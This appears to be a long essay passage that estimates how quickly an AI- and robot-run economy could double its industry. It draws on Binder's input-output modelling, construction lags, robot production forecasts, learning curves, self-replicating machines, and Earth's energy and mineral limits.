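**growth rate = sA − d**

Here s is the share of output that goes into new capital, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the fraction that wears out each year. In the toy economy, A is 0.67 and d is 0.1. Reinvesting everything gives a growth rate of 0.57. Reinvesting half lowers the growth rate to 0.23 and raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to three. Growth falls by more than half because worn-out machines still need replacing.

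Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This is about twice the doubling time at emergency utilisation before accounting for construction lags, so the estimate seems to count only what is left after replacing worn-out capital.

The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of saving, in which

**growth rate = (g − ρ) ÷ η**

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Binder's figures fit an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10% a year. Surveys and studies mostly put η between 1 and 2, so this is a middling choice.

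Competition could push reinvestment higher. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the other's industry after two years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production brings rapid growth unless people save almost nothing or machines are very slow to copy themselves.

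### Construction lags

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a new plant and its first output. To see its effect, suppose that each unit of capital produces g units of new capital a year, but that these start work only after a lag of L years. The capital that starts work today came from the smaller economy of L years ago:

**dK/dt = g × K(t − L)**

If capital grows steadily at a rate λ, then K(t) is proportional to e^(λt). Substituting this and dividing both sides by e^(λt) gives

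**λ = g × e^(−λL)**

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the time it takes to build plants matters more when growth is faster. The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was when it started the plants that are opening now.

| Growth rate without a lag | Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 per year | 10 months | 12 months |
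| 8 per year | 1 month | 2.4 months |
| 80 per year | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 800 per year | 8 hours | 16 days |

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, as in the first row, it barely slows growth. When the lag is long, it mostly determines the doubling time, and making the machines more productive does little to shorten it. Between the last two rows, productivity rises tenfold, but the doubling time falls by less than half. To double every few days, an economy would also have to build its plants in days.

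Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. The average lag between installing materials and opening the plant is only about half the construction time, because builders keep adding materials until just before the opening. Even with a two-year average lag for buildings and none for equipment, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, and industry would still double every 17 months.

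Lags also lengthen the doubling time proportionally less when growth is slower. In the emergency column, lags raise the doubling time from 12 months to 14, which corresponds to a lag of about three and a half months in the simple equation. If that economy reinvested only half of its output after replacements, it would double in about 26 months, slightly less than twice the 14 months.

### Methods designed for cheap labour

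Part 1 keeps every industry's 2017 methods but replaces people with robots. In Part 3, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if it chose methods to suit cheap labour and rapid growth, still without new technology. The starting point, with a separate lag for each industry, is a growth rate of 0.68 per year, or a doubling time of about 12 months.

Removing what only human workers need raises the rate to 0.88 and shortens the doubling time to nine and a half months. Most of the saving comes from offices, followed by services such as management and administration. Binder also cuts the cost of factory buildings and vehicles by 10%, because they would no longer need things like toilets and driver's cabs. This step is the best grounded, because it is fairly clear what an unstaffed mine or factory could do without.

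Better management adds less. Plants at the 90th percentile of their industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things that AI could improve. The rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. Some of the improvement would also save labour, which would be cheap anyway. This makes Davidson and Hadshar's two- to fourfold gain from AI management look too high, at least for methods already in use. Without that gain, their factory estimate goes back to between one and two years.

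Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. In an economy that doubles every year, it would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much larger stock, and its materials would have been more useful elsewhere. It is hard to know how far engineers could take this. The AI model Claude supplied the limits for each type of equipment, and Binder says no measurements support them.

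Factories could also use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimated the effect from studies of how firms respond to small changes in wages, and had to extrapolate to a wage fall of more than 90%. Binder warns against taking these numbers too seriously. Together, the four changes give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 per year, or a doubling about every six months.

Old production methods provide a check on this. Since 1947, the maximum self-reproduction rate of the US economy with free labour has fallen by more than half, because manufacturers replaced workers with machinery. Methods that use many workers and little equipment are expensive at today's wages but would be attractive if labour cost almost nothing. Binder used a computer to choose the best method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to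 compare across the years.

The most reliable comparisons involve goods that statisticians count in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Using only these and excluding what human workers need, Binder got a growth rate of 1.12 per year, which means doubling every seven and a half months. Adding better management, cheaper equipment and the less reliable comparisons raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 per year, a doubling time of four and a half to five months.

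Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which means doublings in four to eight months. The slow end has reasonable support, but the fast end requires several uncertain gains to add up. The whole range assumes that regulation causes no delay and that construction matches the fastest examples so far. It also leaves out consumption. If half of net output went to consumption, the doubling time would be roughly eight to 16 months. One to two years therefore seems a better estimate for the first doublings. Industry might double every four to eight months once it has rebuilt itself around robots.

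### Chips and customers

Some readers of Binder's series doubted that chip production could double every year, because chip factories are extremely complex and their most advanced machines have long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants earlier. Binder conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the tables.

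Whether this reply works depends on the growth rate. By the lag equation, in an economy growing at a rate λ, a lag of L years multiplies the capital tied up in an industry by e^(λL). Suppose an industry would take up 0.5% of the economy without a lag, and its plants take three years to build. At a growth rate of 0.8, its share rises about elevenfold, to between 5% and 6%, which the economy could support. At a growth rate of 2, the multiplier is about 400, and the industry would need twice the whole economy. Slow chip plants are therefore compatible with yearly doublings but could rule out doublings every four months, unless the economy found faster ways to build them or managed with simpler chips.

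People might also not want so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everybody the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only a little over three doublings, while the 35-tonne probe needs about seven. The later doublings would need another motive, such as military competition or a government or company pursuing a very large project. An automated economy can keep growing without more consumer demand if its owners keep ordering machines. Whether they would is a political question and can't be worked out from the input-output tables.

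### Tasks that still need people

Many economists expect much slower growth because they think some tasks will hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They argue that automation has helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. But when tasks depend on each other, the ones that improve slowly eventually limit output. If software is 2% of the economy, even an infinite amount of it would make the economy only about 2% richer.

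*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites economists' projections that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest of their scenarios, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a doubling time of nearly six years, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blog's author expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30%.

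Much of this disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do everything. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Binder's calculation begins after that point, so someone could accept both and conclude that yearly doublings are possible but will start late.

Weak links also matter less for a launch than for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek show that capital can multiply rapidly even if consumer goods and services still depend on human labour. A shortage of nurses or teachers would hold down GDP without stopping robots from building power plants.

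A physical task that only people could do would be more serious. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds such tasks to economist Pascual Restrepo's model, in which computers can do all the work that growth requires. If even one essential physical task can't be automated, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. The paper assumes that such tasks exist, so it is not evidence that they do.

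Binder answers that people could leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before it ran short of them, and by then somebody would probably have automated those tasks too. The 35-tonne probe needs 154-fold growth in energy supply, so at today's staffing levels no more than about one task in 150 could still need people. Moving people in from unrelated industries could relax this limit somewhat, but a launch that needs 20 or 30 doublings requires almost complete automation of the industries behind it.

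In other models, automation might remove its own bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that makes machines better at their existing tasks and allows them to take on new ones. Growth can then explode even when tasks depend strongly on each other, although automation may at first stay within a few industries while people do most of the work elsewhere. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the outcome depends on whether automation spreads fast enough.

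Natural resources could also be a weak link. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of the economy below 5%. In their standard model, with a 5% share and no new technology, each doubling of machinery raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Output per machine would be about a fifth lower after seven doublings and two-thirds lower after 31. If industry could find no substitute for some fixed resource, growth would eventually stop.

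Economic data so far show little sign of any of this. Trammell and Korinek found no rise in the overall growth rate, and no evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines had begun to drive their own expansion. They add that such statistics would give little warning of a sudden take-off after research is automated.

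## The start-up period before full-speed growth

Industry might double every year or two once AI and robots run all of it, but hardly any such industry will exist when transformative AI arrives. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools (the machines that cut and shape parts for other machines) and almost no robots that can work by themselves. Even with AI running it, a shopping centre can't produce turbines, so the first years have to go into building the right kinds of factories.

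### Converting the economy

Binder modelled this conversion for the United States, using the same kind of input-output tables as for full-speed growth but with only 71 industries. A much simpler calculation gives a rough idea of the time it takes. Suppose investors put a fraction f of yearly national output Y into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate λ. Its capital K then follows

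**dK/dt = λK + fY**

If producing Y takes capital worth k years of output, the automated sector matches the old economy when K reaches kY. That happens after

**t = ln(1 + λk ÷ f) ÷ λ**

About 13% of US output goes into buildings, housing and equipment. If investors put that share into the sector each year, and the sector grows at 0.6 per year with capital worth three years of its output, total output doubles in four and a half years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes twelve and a half years. Investing 130 times less adds only eight years because the sector generates most of its own growth.

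The full model treats each industry separately. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and which industries to expand. Consumption stays at today's level, no industry can produce more than its plants allow, and new plants need materials that other growing industries also need. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to reach almost any goal is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final product near the end. For a launch, that means spending years making machines that make more machines before starting on most of the launcher.

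In this model, machinery and metal output double within months because the planner expands them first and they start from a small base. Electricity output grows much more slowly because the industry is already large, which leaves little slack to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce. At present-day working hours, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years, reaches four times its starting level after 6.2 years and eight times after 7.7. If every plant runs day and night, these times fall to 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years.

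Those figures assume that new plants start work immediately and that everything beyond today's consumption goes into growth. Under more realistic assumptions, with plants still running day and night, the first doubling of electricity takes this many years:

| Largest share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

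With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. This is close to Binder's headline result of about four years for the first doubling and two for the second. Investing more than about 70% of output brings almost no further gain, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since much of that stock is housing and people are still using most of the rest.

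The 35-tonne probe needs about ten doublings of electricity from today's level. The first happens during the conversion, so about nine remain after the start-up period. Adding the four-year start-up to the time for all ten would count the first doubling twice. The second doubling is still somewhat slow, taking 1.4 years with plants running day and night and no lags, compared with one year at full speed.

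The model optimistically assumes a planner who never makes a mistake. Binder expects real investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. On the other hand, the model starts from the economy of 2017. By the time transformative AI arrives, companies may already have built many more robots, chip plants and power stations, which would shorten the conversion.

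### Making the first robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, Epoch AI) estimates that robot production doubles about every three years, averaged over five types of robot. On the trend from 2022 to 2025, production of industrial arms doubles every eight years and production of humanoids every six months. Denain and Rivière don't treat the humanoid trend as reliable, because only about 16,000 were made in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

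More recent figures show the same contrast between industrial robots and humanoids. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. At that pace, installations would take ten years to double. Humanoid shipments are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for all of 2026, about three times the 2025 figure.

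Most of these humanoids don't yet make anything. Shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint data in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Service jobs, such as guiding visitors around theme parks, accounted for most of the recent growth, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

Forecasts for 2030 cluster around half a million humanoids a year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 510,000, and the research firm Smart Analytics Global expects half a million, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Coincidentally, today's supply of high-precision reducers could support at most about the same number. A reducer is a set of gears that slows a motor's rotation to produce the force needed to move a heavy limb. Denain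 and Rivière's reference humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any.

The limit could rise quickly. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms that chips need. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, or grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, although simple grippers may be enough for many jobs.

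Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory also takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant there may be quicker, at six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

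They assumed human managers and workers throughout and left out robots that help build robots, so transformative AI should be able to do better. Binder's model reaches 20 million robots in about the fourth year, which would need production near the top of their plausible range. Even then, a shortage of electricity would hold back growth more than a shortage of robots, because robots are only a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy.

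### A conversion modelled on the AI boom

Vladimir Nesov estimated a start-up period of similar length by analogy in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). In Nesov's scenario, AI reasons quickly but takes weeks or months to learn each new set of skills, and it needs two to three years to make robots useful for most work. Over the next three to five years, existing industry switches to robot production until its supply chains are at full capacity. By then, robots do a significant share of the work that people do now and can keep expanding industry by themselves. If this industry doubles every year, it grows a thousandfold in ten more years.

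The three to five years come from comparisons with the car industry and with AI computing, where suppliers took five or six years to reorganise. The yearly doubling is an assumption, so the final ten years are not evidence about growth. The first stage overlaps with the period before transformative AI, which by definition can already direct robots. Counted from transformative AI, Nesov's start-up period is therefore between three and eight years.

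Some commenters on Nesov's post thought this was too slow, because investors and governments would pay for mass production before robots became profitable. Nesov replied that AI data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them didn't reach a trillion dollars a year until several years after ChatGPT had proved successful. That seems a reasonable answer for ordinary investors, but a government that feared falling behind a rival might not wait for profits. Military demand has sped up production before. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter production was growing by 25% a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. But synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry even with government money.

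### People working under AI direction

Until there are enough robots, AI could get more out of human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers carrying phones or other sensors, so that AI can watch what they do, advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. They estimate a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output, and in their forum summary they say it could come within a few years. They get this estimate by multiplying three gains: about twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organisations and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

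The factor of three looks too high. The plant comparisons in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* suggest an organisational gain of only about 1.2, which would bring the total to a little under five. More importantly, skilled workers can't get much more out of a power station that already runs at full capacity. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 3.3 doublings, the usual equivalent of a tenfold gain in output, from a count of electricity doublings.

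Better-directed workers could still shorten the start-up period by running scarce equipment for more hours. Machine-tool plants could add night shifts long before there were robots to staff them, with former office workers learning the job from an AI. In Binder's model, running every plant day and night brings the first doubling of electricity forward by almost two years, before accounting for construction lags. The figures for day-and-night running already include that saving, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

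### Regulation and slow adoption

Binder argues that slow adoption hardly matters, because a few years make little difference when nobody knows whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That works for predicting the calendar date of an industrial explosion, but the delay before a launch is counted from the AI's arrival, so three years of slow adoption lengthen it by three years.

Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled employees than like cars or railways, which needed new infrastructure. This is plausible for office work, but factories may be slower because somebody has to order, install and test the machines. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that Toyota estimates it could need about 400,000 robots from 2028. That is two-thirds of the industrial robots that factories worldwide installed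 in 2025. Most would be conventional machines, some of them replacements for old equipment, and Toyota has not yet approved a budget. Transformative AI would give companies a much stronger reason to hurry, but they would still compete for the same suppliers.

Regulation could slow every round of construction. In the transition model, raising the average lag from six months to a year adds about a year and a half to the first doubling. Waiting for a permit is less wasteful than slow construction because it doesn't tie up steel and machinery in a half-built factory, but it still delays the plant's opening.

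Strict rules in one country wouldn't necessarily delay a launch. Binder points out that factories could move to a more permissive place, whose industry would soon be much larger. The pace would then depend on the most permissive country with enough minerals, energy and suppliers. China already accounts for 59% of new industrial robots and can build factories quickly, so a model based on American industry may overestimate the wait there. But an international agreement to stop the build-out could last for any length of time, which estimates of construction speed can't account for.

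### Three to ten years

A start-up period of three to ten years seems defensible, with five or six years the most likely. Three years would require plants running day and night, very high investment, short construction times and an economy that had already begun to convert. The middle estimate starts from Binder's 4.3 years and adds about a year for permits and hesitant investors. Low investment and one-year construction lags give 6.7 years, and adding three years of slow adoption would bring the total close to ten. If Lee is right that robots still need much better hands and motors, even ten years could be too short.

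Some of this uncertainty could shrink before transformative AI arrives. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in humanoid use at logistics companies and at electronics and car suppliers in the first half of 2027. If those robots do useful work for months without constant repairs, the case for a long hardware delay becomes much weaker. A manufacturer could also test having AI direct human workers in an ordinary factory now. Orders for machine tools and reducers would show whether suppliers were preparing for more than the half a million humanoids a year that forecasters expect. The most useful evidence would be how long new power stations take to go from approval to first power in the countries that build them fastest, since electricity is the slowest part of the conversion.

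## Whether doublings get faster as industry grows

After the start-up period, automated industry might double about once a year if technology stays roughly fixed. But machines usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, so each one takes less time to pay for its own replacement. Each doubling could then be shorter than the one before, and a launch that needs 30 doublings might not take much longer than one that needs 10.

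### Learning curves

A learning curve relates the cost of a product to its cumulative production, the number of units that companies have made so far. Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936 for aircraft. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives it as a power law:

**cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−α)**

The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−α), is the fraction by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost per kilogram of space launch fell by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload sent to space, so α is 0.34. Each doubling of total payload cuts the cost by about 21%, and halving the cost takes 1 ÷ α, or about three doublings.

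Call the number of doublings that halve the cost k. If a machine costs half as much to make and produces as much as before, an economy of such machines can grow twice as fast, ignoring wear and construction lags. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on k for robots, so they collected estimates from related sectors:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
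| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |

They concluded that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

The industrial ranges in the table refer to doublings of production, while the figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy refer to doublings of research effort. Davidson and Hadshar connect the two by assuming that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. That seems reasonable, since more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. But the figure for chips doesn't mean that making 15% more chips halves their cost.

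It is also unclear whether production causes the savings. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. However, production has mostly grown at a steady exponential rate, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that under such growth, a law based on production and a law based on time predict nearly the same costs. Their predictions differ much more when decades of growth happen in a few years. If industry doubles seven times in seven years, machines become five times cheaper with a k of 3. If costs instead halve every ten years regardless of production, machines become only 1.6 times cheaper over those seven years, unless AI also speeds up the research behind the trend.

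Another problem is that these curves measure cost in money, which includes wages. Most manufactured goods have become much cheaper to make since 1947, but mainly because they need less labour, and the maximum self-reproduction rate fell over the same period. Similarly, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, the cost of building a chip plant has doubled about every four years even as chips improved. Engineers in an automated economy would have good reason to save on machinery instead, but past learning rates are poor evidence of how quickly they would succeed. This favours the upper part of the range for k.

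### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Many economists think that each improvement takes more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The working-paper version estimates that research productivity in the whole US economy halves about every 13 years, so research must double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

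This sounds like an argument against faster doublings, but the table already takes it into account. In the model behind these estimates,

**growth rate of productivity = growth rate of research effort ÷ β**

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The working paper puts β at 3.4 for the whole economy, 0.2 for chips and as high as 7.2 for corn yields. If research effort doubles along with industry, productivity doubles once every β doublings, so β plays the role of k. A high β makes the acceleration slower but doesn't prevent it. Acceleration would end if research effort stopped growing, for instance because experiments needed something that industry could not multiply.

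*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. It followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per dollar of research had risen, while the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had not weakened. Something other than a shortage of ideas seems to have held growth back. If so, β partly measures factors such as regulation and market structure, and an automated economy might improve faster than the table suggests. But patents cover only some ideas, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period, so the results may be weak evidence about how hard it is to invent a better machine tool.

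### How much time learning saves

Suppose the first k doublings take T each. The growth rate then doubles, so the next k doublings take half as long each, the k after those a quarter as long, and so on:

**total time = kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT at most**

With a T of one year and a k of 3, seven doublings take 3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 1 × ¼ = 4.75 years. Forty-two take just under six years, compared with 42 years at a constant rate. The table gives the time in years for different values of k, all with a first doubling of one year:

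| k | 7 doublings | 20 doublings | 31 doublings | 42 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 15.0 | 17.6 | 18.9 |
| No learning | 7 | 20 | 31 | 42 |

Learning saves only a few years on a launch that needs seven doublings, but it could save decades on one that needs 30 or 40. It also makes the number of doublings matter less. The heavy replicator's 24 extra doublings take 24 years at a constant rate but only 15 months when k is 3. The length of the first doubling, T, matters as much as before, because every number in the table is proportional to it.

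In reality, costs would fall gradually instead of halving all at once after every k doublings. Industrial capital K would then follow

**dK/dt = λ₀K × (K ÷ K₀)^(1/k)**

where K₀ is the starting capital and λ₀ the starting growth rate. The total time falls from 2kT to 1.44kT, or about 4.3 years in the same example. At that point, the equation gives infinite capital, so it must fail at some earlier date.

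### Doublings in less than a second

Extrapolating faster doublings can fail badly, as Davidson and Hadshar's own figures show. When they wrote, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the planet could support 10^14 of them, a billionfold increase. In the forum version, Davidson and Hadshar started from a doubling time of a year and assumed that cutting it tenfold would take one, three or five tenfold increases in the number of robots. The doubling time ends at a few days in the slowest case, a few hours in the middle case and 0.03 seconds in the fastest, which is less time than light takes to cross Earth's diameter.

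The billionfold increase is also too large for this purpose, because the starting doubling time describes all of industry, including factories and power plants, while the starting quantity includes only humanoids. The energy budget of 10^16 watts is about 500 times today's world energy supply, which leaves room for nine doublings on Earth instead of 30. Nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to between six and seven weeks with a k of 3, or to about three and a half months with a k of 5. Davidson and Hadshar do mention that industry will have less time to accelerate if it starts closer to Earth's limits.

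### Flies, rats and algae

Davidson and Hadshar also looked to biology for a limit on doubling speed. At 29°C, fruit flies become adults in seven days, and females can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, so the population doubles in little more than a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that days or weeks would be a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robot doublings. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* used a similar comparison to suggest that a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

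A reader of their forum post objected that evolution sets no such bound. Flies needn't limit how fast factories double, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit a vehicle's. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Machines might double faster than flies, but also might double more slowly, because flies may be unable to rebuild an economy.

Binder makes a similar point in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances. Rats and flies also eat food that other organisms made, while an industrial economy has to start from rock. Denain and Ho's essay for Epoch AI called the fruit fly comparison a nice existence proof but weak evidence. That seems right, because the fact that some matter can copy itself quickly doesn't mean a chip plant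 can.

### Smaller machines

Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine artificial replicators, most of them only designs, and fitted the trend

**replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10^7 × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)**

A replicator that weighs one-sixteenth as much as another copies itself in half the time. The formula gives a copying time of about seven months for a one-kilogram replicator and ten years for a 100-tonne one, although NASA's design for a 100-tonne lunar factory assumed one year. Smaller machines should copy themselves faster because a robot arm can move at the same speed whatever its size, so a shorter arm finishes each movement sooner.

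In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman applied this to an ordinary workshop. Feynman estimated from the price and weight of machine tools that a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop, and a professional machinist agreed. Shrinking everything to a fifth of its size makes the work five times faster. Robots that never rest make it another four times faster, but their clumsiness doubles the time. The shop would therefore copy itself in 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. It would be a metal box about a metre across, weighing 50 kilograms, and would keep copying itself at that size until it was time to build larger machines.

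The estimate leaves out some of the hardest parts. Each new shop needs a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other non-steel components, and most of its software runs in a data centre elsewhere. Shrinking the shop also makes its motors and ovens relatively larger, and a steel mill has a minimum size because small batches of molten steel lose heat too fast. In Feynman's scenario, there are a billion shops after three years. At three kilowatts each, they would use about as much electricity as the world does now, and the rest of industry would have to supply a million tonnes of starter packs. A commenter argued that most of the effort in making such a machine goes into those imported parts, and Feynman accepted that they are worth far more per kilogram than the steel. So five weeks is a plausible doubling time for simple metalworking machinery, but not for the economy that supports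 it.

Nanotechnology would take the shrinking much further, using molecule-sized tools to build things atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle suggest that replicators of this kind, which nobody has built, might copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. They say a millionfold expansion would take about two and a half days, though the 20 doublings it requires would take less than six hours at that speed. Binder argues that nanotechnology would still have to store power overnight and send it over long distances, so energy doublings would take weeks. If it could do everything locally, energy alone would not rule out doublings in several days. An early breakthrough of this kind is the best reason to expect a much shorter wait than learning curves imply, but the time taken to develop it would count as part of the delay.

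### The part that learns slowest

Speeding up one sector soon stops helping, as in the toy economy of steel mills and a machine shop. In Part 4, Binder calculated a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year with current technology, or a doubling every seven months. Making energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

The same thing happens with learning. Suppose 90% of the first doubling, which takes a year, is spent reproducing machines that improve with a k of 3, and the other 10% is spent on something that never improves. Seven doublings take five years, hardly more than before. But 42 take 9.6 years instead of six, and no doubling can take less than five weeks. A construction lag that stays at three months similarly raises the time for 42 doublings to about 8.7 years. Industry could replace a slow component with a substitute that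 improves faster, so the limit on doubling times comes from the slowest component without such a substitute.

The shortest possible doubling time is uncertain. Rats, the miniature machine shop and the energy payback time of very light solar panels all suggest weeks, but each leaves out some of what industry needs. Without nanotechnology, a minimum of one to three months seems reasonable. Forty-two doublings would take about eight years with a one-month minimum and a k of 3, or 15.5 years with a three-month minimum and a k of 5. The minimum doesn't affect the first seven doublings, which take 4.75 years in the faster case and six in the slower one.

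## Energy, minerals and heat on Earth

Building faster only helps while industry has room to grow. Earth has a fixed amount of land, ore and sunlight, and can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Starting from today's 20 terawatts, energy supply could double about eight times before solar panels covered all the land, and about 13 times before industry used as much power as the Sun delivers to the whole planet. The first few doublings could also be difficult, because oil and gas can't support many of them and today's solar plants take much longer to reproduce themselves.

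### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power plant works like the payback time of a factory or robot, but counts energy instead of money. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Panels that put all their output into making more panels could then grow by at most a tenth per day, however cheap everything else became:

**maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time**

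In this example, the panels could double about once a week.

In Part 4 of the series on the industrial explosion, Binder calculated payback times from the US input-output tables. Today's power stations pay back in about 30 days, and oil and gas extraction in about 40. Large solar plants need much more equipment per unit of power. If the whole economy ran on electricity from such plants, they would take 1.6 years to pay back, which would limit growth to 0.64 per year.

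The economy would grow more slowly than that, because it also has to reproduce its steel mills and machine tools. Binder gets a growth rate of 0.48 per year on today's solar technology and 1.15 on the current energy mix, or a doubling every 17 months and every seven months respectively. Seven doublings would take ten years on solar and a little over four on the current mix.

### Oil, gas and the switch to electricity

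Industry can't keep growing on its current energy mix for long. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have extracted about half of all recoverable oil, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Doubling the world's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion of those, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction. Quadrupling the capital stock would largely exhaust the oil.

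Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal would last longer. Chemical plants can turn both into liquid fuel, so a shortage of oil wouldn't stop growth by itself. But burning coal on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so electricity from other sources has to take over within the first two or three doublings.

Part 1 compares several ways to do this. Its growth rates are lower than those in Part 4 because it keeps offices and other things that only human workers need:

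| Energy source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Current mix, oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

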